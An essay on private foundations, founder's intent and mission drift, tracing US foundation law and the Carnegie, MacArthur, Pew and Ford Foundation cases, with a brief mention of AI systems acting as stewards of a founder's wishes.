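# Founders' Intent, Foundation Drift and AI Stewards That Would Not Drift

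## How a foundation outlives its founder

A private foundation is a charity that runs on its own fund, usually supplied by one person (the founder) or one family. It invests the fund and gives part of it away each year, mostly as grants to other charities. The Carnegie Corporation (1911) and the Rockefeller Foundation (1913) set the American pattern of a very large fund with a broad purpose. When the founder dies, the fund carries on, and people the founder may never have met decide what to do with it.

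Founder's intent is what the founder wanted done with the money. Drift is a lasting departure from that intent that neither the founder nor the founding documents authorised. People have long argued over whether drift is a betrayal or a useful correction. A newer question is whether an AI could hold a foundation to its founder's wishes for generations.

In US tax law, every charity counts as a private foundation unless it can show otherwise. *Private Foundations and Spending Rules* (Susan Gary, 2019) traces the category to 1969, when Congress separated foundations from churches, schools, hospitals and charities that get enough of their income from the public. Congress wrote stricter rules for foundations because one funded by a single family's fortune doesn't have to keep showing donors how it uses their money, as a charity that raises money every year does.

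### Trust or corporation

A founder can set up a foundation as a charitable trust or a nonprofit corporation. In a trust, the founder hands property to trustees, who must manage it solely for a charitable purpose. A nonprofit corporation owns the money itself, is run by a board of directors, and may not distribute profits to the people who control it. Here, "trustees" includes directors unless the difference matters.

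A foundation's founding document depends on its legal form. *What Do We Mean By* (2002), a short glossary from the National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP), uses "governing instrument" for the document that contains a foundation's purposes, specifies whether it must last for ever, and sometimes restricts who may succeed to control. For a trust this is the indenture, the signed terms on which the founder gives the property. For a corporation it is the articles of incorporation, or charter. Corporations nearly always have bylaws too, but these cover routine governance and rarely mention purposes. A founder can write the purposes as broadly as "charitable" or as narrowly as poor relief and charity hospitals in Peru.

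A foundation's legal form affects how long the founder's terms survive. A corporation can hire staff and sign contracts more easily than a trust, and it protects its directors better against lawsuits. But its board can sometimes amend the charter or bylaws by a simple majority vote, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Choosing a non-operating private foundation*. The Roundtable, an association of American donors that campaigns for donor intent, sees real advantages in a trust for that reason. Changing the terms of a charitable trust generally takes a court case, and Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, note that the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, must be a party to it.

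### Why a charity may last for ever

A private trust, such as one a parent sets up for children and grandchildren, traditionally could not tie up property indefinitely. The rule against perpetuities prevented this by limiting gifts that depend on an uncertain event. Suppose a man leaves a farm to his daughter but adds that it must go to a neighbour's family if anyone ever cuts down the wood. No buyer will pay full price for the farm while that condition remains. Under the rule, the uncertainty must end within twenty-one years of the death of someone who was alive when the gift took effect, or the conditional gift fails.

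*Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008), a study of Canadian law, puts that period at over a century if the people whose lifetimes determine it are young enough. But in places that follow the English precedent *Saunders v. Vautier*, once everyone's share is certain, the beneficiaries can agree to close the trust and take the money, which ends the control of the person who set it up.

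A charitable trust serves a purpose, and nobody owns a share in it that could become certain or be cashed in. Courts let its founder lock up the capital forever. A nonprofit corporation achieves permanence more directly, because it does not die with the people who run it. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the US Supreme Court's 1819 decision on a college charter, Chief Justice Marshall counted immortality among a corporation's most important properties and wrote that a corporation allows a long succession of people to act "like one immortal being".

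The usual justification for letting charitable trusts last forever is public benefit. Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities* quotes a US appeals court that allowed them to be perpetual because they serve "objects of permanent interest and benefit to the public". *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* finds this justification weak, with some reason. The legal definition of charity already includes public benefit, so this nearly amounts to letting charities last forever because they are charities. The justification would be stronger if the privilege brought in gifts that people would not otherwise make, but the article found no Canadian data showing that. Each generation bears the full cost of locking up the capital and gets only the income.

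The difference between foundations and private trusts has also narrowed. By 2003, when *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* appeared, at least seventeen US jurisdictions had relaxed the rule against perpetuities, which in effect limits how long private trusts can last.

### What the 5 percent rule does

Before 1969 a donor could take the tax deduction at once and leave the money invested in a foundation indefinitely. Gary cites a 1962 survey in which only about a quarter of private foundations paid out as much as their annual income. Congress responded by setting a minimum, and a grant-making foundation must now distribute roughly 5 percent of the value of its investment assets each year. Grants to independent public charities and the reasonable costs of making them count towards the total. A foundation with $1 billion invested owes about $50 million and has an extra year to pay it. If it distributes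 only $40 million, it owes the government a tax of 30 percent on the missing $10 million, or $3 million.

In 1969 Senator Gore proposed limiting every foundation to twenty-five years, but the Senate voted it down. Mintz and Hagle, in *Perpetuity or Bust*, recount that Congress instead set a minimum payout rate of 6 percent, then cut it to 5 percent in 1976. Both work in the general counsel's office of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grant-maker, and they defend a board's freedom to set its own pace of spending. They describe the rate as a political compromise that would let a foundation invest cautiously, pay the minimum and still keep its real value. They cite a DeMarche Associates study that modelled spending from 1950 to 1998. In the model, a foundation paying 5 percent was giving away more each year by 1968 than it would have at 6 percent, because more of its fund had stayed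 invested. Those were mostly good decades for American investors, so the crossover might come later in a worse half-century. Many foundations now treat the minimum as their target, and Mintz and Hagle quote an estimate that about 70 percent of foundations are perpetual.

The payout rule sets how much a foundation must spend and excludes some kinds of recipient, but it does not require that spending to serve the founder's purpose. A foundation endowed to protect songbirds could satisfy the rule by funding opera houses. Any objection would have to be based on state law.

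### Who holds power once the founder dies

Drift hardly arises while the founder is alive, because the founder or the family usually makes the decisions, and a founder who changes course has changed the intent. Once the founder dies, this is no longer possible, and somebody has to fill the empty board seats. The governing instrument can specify how. If it doesn't, the board often fills them itself. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *Election, designation, and appointment of directors*, for example, the directors of a nonprofit corporation without members elect their successors unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise.

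On a self-perpetuating board, the trustees choose their own successors. The founder picks the first trustees, perhaps old friends or business partners. Those trustees pick the next ones, who may have met the founder. After a few rounds, all the trustees know the founder only through documents.

Marshall thought a self-perpetuating board protected the founder. New Hampshire had enlarged Dartmouth's board to twenty-one, let the state's executive appoint the new members, and put a mostly state-appointed board of overseers above it. The Court struck this down as a breach of contract. The college's founders, Marshall reasoned, had bargained for a system that would keep its government for ever in the hands of "persons approved by themselves", and the trustees now stood in the founders' place. He allowed that the state's plan might be good for the college, but it was contrary to the donors' will,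 which he treated as decisive. Strictly, though, the founders had approved only the first trustees and the method of choosing their successors.

Directors owe a duty of obedience, which Carlson and Calder define as following the law and abiding by the organisation's mission and governing documents. In a corporation, the directors may be able to amend those documents themselves.

Few people can hold a foundation's directors to its founder's intent. *Members as Monitors in Search of the Ideal Nonprofit Principal*, a comment in the Columbia Law Review, uses law professor David Schizer's test, under which a good overseer needs incentive, influence and information. The people a charity serves often have the incentive and the information, but they usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a case to court. Living donors can at least threaten to stop giving, but a dead founder cannot, and a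 foundation has no shareholders to vote its directors out.

Almost without exception, only the state attorney general can enforce a gift after the donor's death, according to *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), which was written by state and federal officials who do this work. The standard reason, given in the 1964 California case *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, is that a charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite group, so no one person can speak for them, and few people would take on the burden of a lawsuit anyway.

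The attorney general can also decline to act. In *Ames v. Attorney General* (1955), a Massachusetts court held that it could not review the attorney general's refusal to allow a suit against a college for an alleged breach of charitable trust. The office does not run charities day to day. Only thirteen states required charitable trusts to register when Carlson and Calder wrote, and in the others the attorney general mostly waits for someone else to report a problem. *Members as Monitors* cites a survey finding that in 31 percent of US jurisdictions no more than one full-time employee oversaw all charities.

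Courts also wait for a case to reach them. The Maine Legislature's *Role of court in administration of trust* is a typical piece of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some version. It lets a court intervene when an interested person asks it to or another law provides for it, and there is no continuing supervision unless the court orders it. Someone with standing therefore has to notice drift and be willing to sue before a judge hears about it. In some states a dissenting trustee can sue. The court may then enforce the founder's terms or loosen them, either by changing how the trust is run (deviation) or by replacing a failed purpose with a similar one (cy près).

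A founder can give an outside party a reason to watch the trustees. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* describes an English case, *Christ's Hospital v. Grainger*, in which a testator left property to the corporation of Reading for charitable purposes. If Reading neglected or misused the trust for a whole year, the property was to go to the corporation of London for the benefit of Christ's Hospital, a different charity. This happened about two hundred years after the testator's death, and the court upheld the transfer.

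### The dead hand

Lawyers use the term "dead hand" for control over property by the wishes of someone who has died. Dobris, in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities*, describes the rule as a way to limit such control to a reasonable period. A charitable founder can largely escape that limit.

Some people worry mainly that trustees will abandon the founder's intentions. They can point to boards that choose their own successors, to thinly staffed regulators, and to the Ford Foundation, whose founding family gave up control without leaving instructions. In a 2020 review of the governing documents of the fifty largest US private foundations, Milway and Galligan concluded that boards have "room to maneuver, perhaps more than they realize" (cited in Mintz and Hagle). The donor-intent movement, a loose alliance of donors, lawyers and advocacy groups, sees such findings as a warning and wants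 to bind trustees more tightly.

Others worry that the founder will rule people who never agreed to it. Gary recounts that soon after Carnegie and Rockefeller set up their foundations, a federal commission accused founders of using them to hold on to personal power. A more general objection is that if one generation could fix the use of its property for ever, every later generation would lose the freedom that the first had. Circumstances also change. Medicine may cure the disease that a fund exists to relieve, or inflation may erode its income. Both sides often cite the Barnes Foundation, whose founder left exact instructions that a court later changed.

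The discretion that lets trustees change course when the disease their foundation fights is cured also lets them forget what the founder wanted, but a founding document strict enough to prevent this will preserve the founder's mistakes.

Until now, mortal people have had to interpret even the strictest founding document. In practice, Marshall's immortal being has been a succession of trustees who retire, argue and are persuaded by new colleagues. An AI steward, meaning an AI system that makes, directs or checks a foundation's decisions on behalf of an absent or dead founder, might break that pattern if it neither died nor changed its mind.

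## What a founder's intent is, and what counts as drift

Even a steward that never changed its mind would need some statement of the founder's intent to follow. A founder may leave signed terms, a general purpose, decades of published opinions and remarks that friends wrote down later. These don't always agree, and people who argue about whether a foundation has drifted are often relying on different ones.

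### Attempts at a definition

Moody and Peng (2025), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Donor Intent*, complain that people fight over donor intent without having worked out what it is. They searched twenty years of English-language writing for the phrase and related terms, and analysed 56 journal articles, 18 books or chapters, and 451 uses in publications for people who work in philanthropy. They then listed 25 things a donor may have intentions about. Besides the cause, these include where the money goes, who sits on the board, what part the family plays, how much risk to take and when the fund should close.

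Each of these intentions can vary in four ways: how explicit the donor is (specificity), how far other people may change it (openness), how long it should last (permanence) and how hard the donor works to enforce it (influence). Moody and Peng stress that these can vary independently. One of their imagined donors gives everything to whale conservation in the Pacific but lets a team of marine biologists decide how to spend it, so the donor's intent is both specific and open. A founder can therefore be precise without wanting obedience on every point.

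The framework sorts intentions well but is less helpful when two of a founder's intentions conflict, because Moody and Peng deliberately avoid saying how much weight each intention deserves. *Choose Your Battlefield* (Eason, 2016), a law professor's guide to the legal forms a donor can choose, adds that donors also have unwritten expectations. For example, a donor to the Humane Society, an American animal charity, does not expect it to campaign for nuclear disarmament.

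In the donor-intent movement, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Donor Intent Protects Giving* divides donor intent into a charity's compliance with an explicit gift agreement and successors' loyalty to a founder's "values and priorities". The second category is too broad for a foundation because it combines a purpose the founder signed with opinions the founder gave to a newspaper, which are very different kinds of evidence.

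### Five levels, and an empty sanatorium

It helps to separate five levels at which someone can read a founder's intent:

- Written terms are the instructions in the governing instrument.
- The stated purpose is the end that the founder said those instructions should serve.
- Known values and habits are what the founder believed and how the founder gave, on the evidence of letters, speeches and earlier gifts.
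- The informed founder's wish is what the founder would want today, knowing what has happened since.
- Discretion is the founder's permission for successors to decide for themselves.

Suppose a founder leaves $100 million in 1920 for a tuberculosis sanatorium in Ashby, the mill town where she grew up. A sanatorium was a hospital where patients rested for months in clean air, because no drug cured the disease. Her deed requires the trustees to keep 200 beds open in Ashby forever, for the stated purpose of relieving people with tuberculosis. All her life she gave to Ashby's mill families and turned down appeals from anywhere else. She was also a temperance campaigner and would not pay for anyone who drank. In the late 1940s doctors begin treating tuberculosis with antibiotics, and by the 1960s the beds are empty.

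If the trustees follow the written terms, they go on heating and staffing an empty building, which nobody would defend for long. Moody and Peng mention real funds with similar problems, such as endowments for research into diseases that no longer exist and an 1851 fund for travellers passing through St. Louis on the Oregon Trail. The 1851 fund lost its purpose within a few years.

Following the stated purpose would mean spending the money where tuberculosis is now common. The disease still kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries, so the trustees could sell the building and pay for clinics in India, leaving Ashby with nothing.

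Her values and habits are evidence against that, since she never gave a dollar outside the town. They point to a general clinic in Ashby for whatever the mill families now suffer from. But she also made a habit of refusing to help drinkers, so trustees who follow her love of Ashby but ignore her temperance are picking the habits they like.

To ask what she would want today, the trustees have to decide how much she would know. If she learns only that antibiotics work, she may want them distributed. If she also learns that doctors now treat alcoholism as an illness, she may drop her rule about drinkers. If the trustees teach her everything they believe, she will end up agreeing with them. This reading is the most humane of the five but the easiest to abuse, because each thing they teach her makes her wiser and constrains them less, and she isn't there to object.

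If a clause also let the trustees use the fund for any charitable purpose once they thought the beds were no longer needed, they could pay for the clinics in India, the clinic in Ashby or a concert hall. The clause would give them the decision, but it wouldn't show that the founder would have liked what they chose, only that she accepted the risk that she wouldn't.

Levels of intent can conflict even while the founder is alive. In 1914, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative research site, Andrew Carnegie tried to take $10 million back from the Carnegie Corporation, the foundation he had endowed three years earlier, to start a similar body in Britain. His adviser Elihu Root told him that he could not reverse the gift he had signed, even though he now wanted to use the money differently. Carnegie paid for the British body out of money he had kept for his retirement.

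### Changes that resemble drift

Drift is a lasting, unauthorised departure from the founder's intent. The occasional odd grant doesn't count because it isn't lasting. The rest of the definition also excludes several things that critics easily mistake for drift.

The clearest case of change that is not drift is change the founder authorised. In 1905 Carnegie gave $10 million to provide free pensions for college teachers, on whatever conditions his trustees might adopt. After years of study, the trustees decided on a very different scheme, to which the teachers would contribute. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching (1919) recorded in its handbook that he approved the process step by step and judged the results to be "changes in method only". The handbook is the foundation's own account, from a volume about Carnegie's benefactions, so it was unlikely to record any doubts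 he had. Still, the trustees had his written permission and, it seems, his agreement.

A court can also approve a change. If a judge lets the Ashby trustees turn the sanatorium into a chest clinic, the trustees depart from the written terms, perhaps to keep to the purpose. The order makes the change lawful. Passing the court's tests is also good evidence that the change is faithful to the founder's intent, but a judge can misread that intent.

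Sometimes the founder recorded no intent on a point. This is neglect by the founder, and trustees can hardly drift from instructions that never existed. Moody and Peng report that the heirs of David and Lucile Packard, who endowed a large California foundation, wished their parents had been more specific about practical matters. The heirs had to work out much of this from remembered conversations and from what their parents had done. The dispute over the Ford Foundation is partly about whether it is a case of such neglect.

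Reinterpretation in good faith is harder to tell from drift, because the trustees change something and claim the founder would have approved. The Daniels Fund, which the cable-television businessman Bill Daniels endowed, faced complaints after his death that it had moved away from what he would have wanted. Its leaders went back to original documents and the details of his life to decide which changes he would have accepted. This left them with less freedom than before, which is reassuring. If a board keeps consulting the founder's papers and always finds that the founder agrees with it, the papers are probably not constraining its decisions much. Honest trustees can also get the answer wrong, and although their good faith excuses them, the foundation has still drifted.

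Capture means that people with other aims gain control of a foundation and use it for those aims. It is a change in who controls the board, whereas drift is a departure from the founder's intent. If the mayor of Ashby fills the board with allies who spend the fund on a football stadium, capture has produced drift. If the deed allows those allies only to keep running a clinic, there is capture without drift. Telling whether a board was captured or merely persuaded takes evidence of how the trustees got their seats and what they wanted when they did, which a list of grants doesn't provide.

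Drift also depends on how much the founder asked for. Eason argues that an organisation is more likely to dishonour a donor's intentions when the terms are more rigid and last longer. By that reasoning, a foundation should drift less if its founder asks for less. Carnegie and John D. MacArthur both tried something like this.

### Carnegie's letter

Carnegie's *Deed of Gift* (1911), the letter that gave the Carnegie Corporation its first $25 million, also explicitly gave its trustees wide discretion. "No wise man will bind Trustees forever to certain paths, causes or institutions," Carnegie wrote, in a passage reprinted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* (2026). He gave them full authority to change policy, or the causes he had supported, whenever they thought it necessary or desirable, and said they would best conform to his wishes "by using their own judgment".

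Carnegie was famous for building free public libraries, more than 2,800 of them by the time he died. Lenkowsky (2011), in *The Carnegie Corporation Turns 100*, recounts that one trustee, Henry Pritchett, commissioned a report on the libraries, which recommended that the Carnegie Corporation concentrate on good library service and not necessarily on more buildings. James Bertram, a fellow trustee and Carnegie's right-hand man, was furious because he thought this went against Carnegie's wishes. In 1917, while Carnegie was still alive, the Corporation stopped paying for library construction.

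That clearly departed from Carnegie's habits, but it was not drift, because the letter had anticipated changes to the causes he had supported. The fact that he was still alive adds little support for this conclusion, since he was infirm by then and had largely withdrawn from the Corporation's affairs.

The 1970s are a harder test. Carnegie saw philanthropy as a way to spread the benefits of an economic system he thought basically just, and so protect it from people who wanted to overturn it. In 1972 a study financed by the Corporation argued for what its principal author called "what other countries usually call socialism". Lenkowsky, a professor of philanthropic studies, accepts that the trustees mostly stayed in fields Carnegie cared about, such as education, science and international affairs. But he objects that they came to treat inequality as a flaw in the system itself, whereas Carnegie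 had seen it as an unfortunate by-product. He attributes this change to the Corporation's reliance on experts, whose politics changed over the century.

The Philanthropy Roundtable repeats the complaint and calls the 1911 letter an "odd statement" from a man with such firm views. The two sides disagree about whether permission to change "policy or causes" extends to convictions. Carnegie's stated reason for granting it was that conditions on earth "inevitably change", according to the 1935 newspaper article *Men of Wealth*, which quotes the deed. A critic could say that he was allowing for new circumstances and assumed his trustees would think as he did. The first trustees were close associates, and Pritchett remarked that Carnegie had "simply incorporated himself".

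But Carnegie meant the fund to last "for generations untold" and must have known that his friends would not live that long. He had published his convictions at length and could have copied a few into the letter, but he left them out. The better reading is that the Corporation departed from his known values with his permission, which is not drift, even if his admirers regret it.

Carnegie's values would have been hard to use as rules in any case. In his 1889 essays on wealth he wrote that a man who leaves his fortune at death for others to distribute does "nothing worthy", but he later endowed a perpetual foundation. A steward who ranked the essays above his letter of gift would have had to close the Corporation.

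Discretion this wide can justify almost anything. In June 2026 the Corporation began calling itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Ford (2026), the foundation's chief communications officer, quoted Carnegie's line about the trustees' judgment in *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?* and wrote that the new name "honored his wishes". The letter permits the change, but it's hard to see the letter as evidence that Carnegie would have wanted one.

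### MacArthur's remark

John D. MacArthur made a fortune in insurance and property and gave his trustees similar freedom, much less formally. His often-quoted words to them survive only in other people's accounts, which differ in wording but agree on the gist. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Our History*, he tells his first board that he made the money and "you guys will have to figure out what to do with it". The foundation's 2008 commentary, *Tracing MacArthur's History and Legacy*, has him say "Now you figure out how to spend it". Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Inscrutable Billionaire*, a review of Nancy Kriplen's biography, gives a version from an unpublished memoir by William Kirby, the lawyer who set up the foundation. In that version, MacArthur says he is still busy making money and the trustees will have to work out what to do with it "when I'm dead".

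It is less clear whether this was discretion or neglect. Kirby had persuaded MacArthur to set up the foundation as a way to keep his fortune from the tax authorities. When Kirby brought him the papers in 1970, MacArthur's only change was to add his wife's name to the title. The review concludes that MacArthur never took philanthropy seriously.

But in 1976 he gave the *Chicago Tribune* a reason for leaving no instructions. He had seen too many people, including Henry Ford, try to run their estates from the grave. He said that times change and that people don't follow the rules you lay down anyway. In the longer version that InfluenceWatch prints, he adds that he trusts in "the Almighty" that his trustees will do good for the country. A founder who declines to give instructions and explains why has left an intent, though a thin one. Moody and Peng similarly treat the remark as deliberate vagueness.

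He complained that there was "too much government" and called environmentalists "obstructionists", mainly because they got in the way of his Florida developments. The foundation later became a major donor to environmental causes. The 1970 deed also listed, among its purposes, finding ways to avoid waste in government spending. A critic could fairly ask what became of that purpose, and this would be a stronger criticism than one based on his views on environmentalists, which he never made a condition of anything.

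There is also a charge that MacArthur's son Roderick captured the foundation. Roderick, a liberal who had quarrelled with his father for decades, fought a legal battle for it between 1979 and 1981. By the end, according to the review, he had forced out every other board member except Kirby and the broadcaster Paul Harvey. That does look like capture, but MacArthur had accepted Roderick on the first board, so part of the discretion he handed over went to the man who later took control. The foundation was also not obviously on a conservative course before the fight. One of its first two grants, in 1978, was $50,000 to Amnesty International, the human-rights group. Even if Roderick captured the board, it is hard to say what the foundation drifted from.

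### The Pew trusts, where a founder did say

Four children of Joseph Newton Pew, who founded the Sun Oil Company, set up seven charitable funds between 1948 and 1979, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *History*. One of the four, J. Howard Pew, wrote his politics into the terms of his Freedom Trust, which dates from 1957. Philanthropy Roundtable's *J. Howard Pew* quotes its mandate, which was to acquaint Americans with "the evils of bureaucracy" and "the values of a free market", to warn them against socialism, and to promote recognition that Christianity and freedom depend on each other. J. Howard Pew had personally funded the same causes for decades, so the written terms, the purpose and his known values all agree.

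According to the Roundtable, the trustees honoured the mandate for a few years after Pew's death in 1971 and began to abandon it in 1977. Its *Protecting Donor Intent Protects Giving* cites an estimate that by 1994 liberal organisations were receiving 40 times as much from the Pew trusts as conservative ones. That estimate covers all seven funds, but the mandate bound only the Freedom Trust. Pew's final gift to that trust was nearly $100 million, and the other six held about $900 million. If the Freedom Trust still supplied a tenth of the giving in 1994 and gave all of it to conservative organisations, liberal ones could have received at most nine times as much. A ratio of 40 therefore suggests that the trustees were no longer following the mandate, but it doesn't prove it, because the trust's share may have shrunk and the estimate may not have counted churches and Christian colleges as conservative.

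One of several answers from Pew's defenders is that the founders allowed for discretion. Rimel (2012), then the organisation's president, quoted J. Howard Pew II, a younger member of the family, as saying that the founders set up the trusts in 1948 with the flexibility to address new problems. That may well be true of the 1948 fund, but the Freedom Trust came nine years later and its mandate is worded very differently.

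The same statement noted that family members made up half the board and were in "an excellent position to ascertain donor intent". Pew replied similarly, in a letter published by the Capital Research Center (2007), when the writer Martin Morse Wooster alleged that people with no ties to the family had taken over. The reply answers the charge of capture by outsiders well, but it doesn't show that the relatives followed the mandate, and Roderick MacArthur was also a founder's relative.

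The Roundtable also quotes the head of the Pew trusts, without giving a name or date, as saying that times are different now and doubting that anyone really knows how Pew's views "would have played out". This is an argument about the informed founder, and it is weak here because bureaucracy and inflation, unlike the disease in Ashby, have not gone away. If nobody can know what Pew would think today, that seems a reason to fall back on what he wrote.

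Court approval doesn't settle whether a foundation has drifted either. In 2003, the tax authorities and two Pennsylvania courts let Pew change from a set of private foundations into a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Big Change Afoot at Pew Trusts* (2003). The approval concerned Pew's legal and tax status, and the alleged erosion of its founders' intent had begun a quarter of a century earlier. InfluenceWatch claims that the change also abolished the Freedom Trust and its restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's own history, which still describes seven individual funds with the new charity as their sole beneficiary, although a fund can survive while its trustees ignore its mandate.

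The case against Pew is strongest for the Freedom Trust, at the level of written terms. It is much weaker for the other six funds. The original foundation's early priorities included cancer research and the Red Cross, and J. Howard's politics did not bind his brother and sisters. The claim that since 1977 the Freedom Trust has stopped spending its money on the purposes listed in the 1957 mandate could be checked against the grant records, but "Pew betrayed its founders" is too vague to check. Anyone alleging drift has to specify the level and, where there were several founders, whose intent they mean.

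## The Ford Foundation: control given away without instructions

The story of Henry Ford II and the Ford Foundation is probably the best-known story of drift in American philanthropy. *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (Jane Takes On History, 2024) gives a typical account, in which he resigned from the board in 1976 because the foundation had "veered far away from its donor's intent". The quarrel was real, but Henry Ford II was an heir. The money came from his grandfather, the carmaker Henry Ford, and his father Edsel. He had also sat on the board for more than thirty years, and most of the changes critics complain about happened during that time, some with his active help.

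### The charter and the estate tax

Edsel Ford, then president of the Ford Motor Company, set up the foundation in January 1936 with a gift of $25,000. Its charter let it receive and administer funds for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", a phrase the foundation still quotes. The clause names no cause, city or group of people. In *Control Stock*, the historian Eric John Abrahamson (2020) found similar wording at the Lilly Endowment and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation. He calls it boilerplate that lawyers used to allow the widest possible range of giving, for founders who mostly had "very little specific donor intent".

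According to Abrahamson, the Fords mainly wanted to keep control of their company. In the 1930s Congress raised the tax on estates of $50 million or more to 70 percent, and Henry Ford worried that his heirs would have to sell so many shares to pay it that they would lose control. His attorney proposed that Henry and Edsel leave 95 percent of the company's shares, without votes, to a foundation, free of estate tax. The other 5 percent, with all the votes, would go to the family. Abrahamson cites an estimate that this saved the heirs $321 million.

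Henry otherwise did not much like foundations. He generally believed that charity encouraged dependence, that profits did more good when reinvested in business, and that endowments became slow and served their own insiders. Until his death in 1947, the foundation gave away only about $1 million a year. Its grants went largely to Michigan charities and schools until 1950, according to the Ford Foundation's *Annual Report 1965* (1965). One early series of grants helped build the Edison Institute, now the Henry Ford Museum, near Detroit.

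### How the family gave up control

Edsel died in 1943 and Henry four years later. Their bequests brought the foundation about $474 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Ford Foundation*, and made it the largest in the world. Henry Ford II, who had succeeded his father, Edsel, as its president, had a fortune to give away and almost no guidance on how to do it.

In 1948 Henry Ford II signed a document renouncing the family's control, as Martin Morse Wooster recounts in Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018). That left him and his brother Benson with two votes on a board of sixteen. Wooster, whose complaint about the Pew trusts came up earlier, also devotes fourteen pages to Ford II in a book on donor intent. Ford II explained the decision in 1952 to the Cox Committee, which was investigating foundations. With so much money,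 he testified, "it would hardly be right for one family" to decide how to spend it.

He and the other trustees also asked a committee of seven, led by the San Francisco lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, what the foundation should do. The committee recommended turning the local charity into an international one that would reduce poverty and promote peace, democratic values and educational opportunity. Its suggestions, summarised in Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report*, included research to help policy makers, support for the social sciences and academic exchange. The trustees approved the plan unanimously. The foundation's history dates the vote to 1949, while Wooster dates Ford II's approval to 1953. The foundation had already opened an office in Delhi by then.

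Ford II chaired the board from 1950, and under him the foundation moved quickly away from its origins. In 1953 the trustees decided to base it in New York. In early 1956 it began selling its Ford shares to the public, which ended the family's sole control of the company. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported that outside investors would get 60 percent of the votes. Family control was the one aim the founders had plainly built the foundation to serve, and the foundation served it for twenty years.

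By 1973 Ford II regretted part of this. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he told an oral history interviewer, and he blamed himself for having been "so stupid as a young kid". In the same interview he said he still thought the Gaither Report was good. The law professor Joel Fleishman quotes these remarks in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* and calls them "donor remorse", though Ford II regretted only giving up control and had no complaint about the mission.

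The sharpest change in grant-making came under McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who became president in 1966. His predecessor's staff had treated race as a forbidden subject. In August 1966, Bundy called full equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*, the share of domestic programme spending that went to grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. Most of the money for civil rights groups went to moderate ones. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, schooling and housing, received by far the most.

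Even so, many white supremacists called for a boycott of Ford cars, apparently unaware that the company and the foundation were separate, and dealers were furious. So Ford II had a commercial reason to object as well as any political one. He remained a trustee for six years after 1970. With only one vote, he can't be responsible for every grant, and he may have argued against some of these. But Fleishman reports that he played a dominant role in choosing the foundation's successive senior officers, which makes it hard to call him a bystander.

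### The hospital

The critics' best evidence is the quarrel over the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Henry Ford and his wife Clara helped found it in 1915, and Henry Ford Health's *A History of Giving* describes the family routinely paying its annual deficits. After the Detroit riots of 1967 the hospital was short of money. Benson Ford, the president of its board, asked the foundation for help three times without success. When Ford II tried, Bundy told him that giving to hospitals was "not part of our program".

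Ford II's wife, Cristina, then confronted Bundy and told him that the old man "gave it to you instead of his own children!" That was half true, because Henry had given the foundation most of the company's value, but the gift also let his family keep the company without selling shares to pay the estate tax.

Robert McNamara, another trustee, eventually changed Bundy's mind, and the foundation gave the hospital $100 million in 1973. Bundy described the grant as "terminal", meaning no more would follow. Ford II later told *The New York Times* that getting it had been like pulling teeth. According to Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, another trustee replied that Ford II should have had to pull teeth, and asked whether any other hospital had received as much.

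Wooster takes the story of these refusals from a family history by Peter Collier and David Horowitz. In its own account, the hospital leaves them out and thanks both brothers for securing the grant. According to the same account, the hospital had to set up an office to raise money from other donors, and $75 million of the grant went into a fund in ten yearly instalments. That fund was worth almost $257 million by 1997, even after years of paying for research. This was a generous parting grant from a foundation with no hospital programme, although the family had to push hard for it.

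### The resignation letter

On 11 December 1976 Ford II resigned in a letter to his fellow trustees. A month later *The New York Times* put the resignation on its front page, under a headline about appreciation for capitalism, and that theme has dominated discussion of the letter ever since. In 2003 a Detroit newspaper was still reporting that he had "stormed out of a board meeting", which Fleishman says never happened.

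Ford II wrote that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism", and he found it hard to see any recognition of this in anything it did. He thought the universities it supported understood it even less. But in the longer passage reprinted in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, he said he was not playing the tycoon who thinks everyone in philanthropy is a socialist. He was only suggesting that the system that made the foundation possible was "very probably" worth preserving, and he asked the trustees and staff to consider how the foundation might "strengthen and improve its progenitor".

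Other complaints in the letter concerned management, and a critic of any political persuasion could have made most of them. The foundation had half its former income, he wrote, but was still working on as many problems as it had a decade or more earlier, and he suspected it was spreading itself thin. He also wrote that the staff were turning inward and resisting outside ideas. The public had only a "blurred" idea of the foundation, Time reported.

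The letter also contained praise, which popular versions tend to leave out. Ford II wrote of his "pride in the foundation" and its "magnificent record of achievement". Fleishman accepts that Ford II disliked particular grants, including those to public-interest law firms, but thinks he left mainly because his influence was fading and it was time to move on. Wooster thinks donor intent was a major reason and points to the hospital. Both explanations could be right, since it must have been frustrating for a Ford to plead for the Ford family's hospital before a board he had once controlled. But the hospital is unlikely to have been the sole cause, because the grant came three years before the letter.

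Henry Ford II's resignation letter made little difference inside the foundation. Stars and Stripes (1977), the American military's newspaper, reported that many programme officers said that if he felt so strongly, he should have stayed and helped to change things. In his annual review, Bundy praised Ford for broadening the board, which Ford had come to regret. The letter also alarmed conservative donors, including the industrialist John Olin, who told his trustees to spend all of his foundation's money and close it.

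### Whether it was drift

To show that the Ford Foundation drifted, a critic needs to establish that the founders had a definite intent, that later grants departed from it, and that neither the founders nor the charter authorised the departure.

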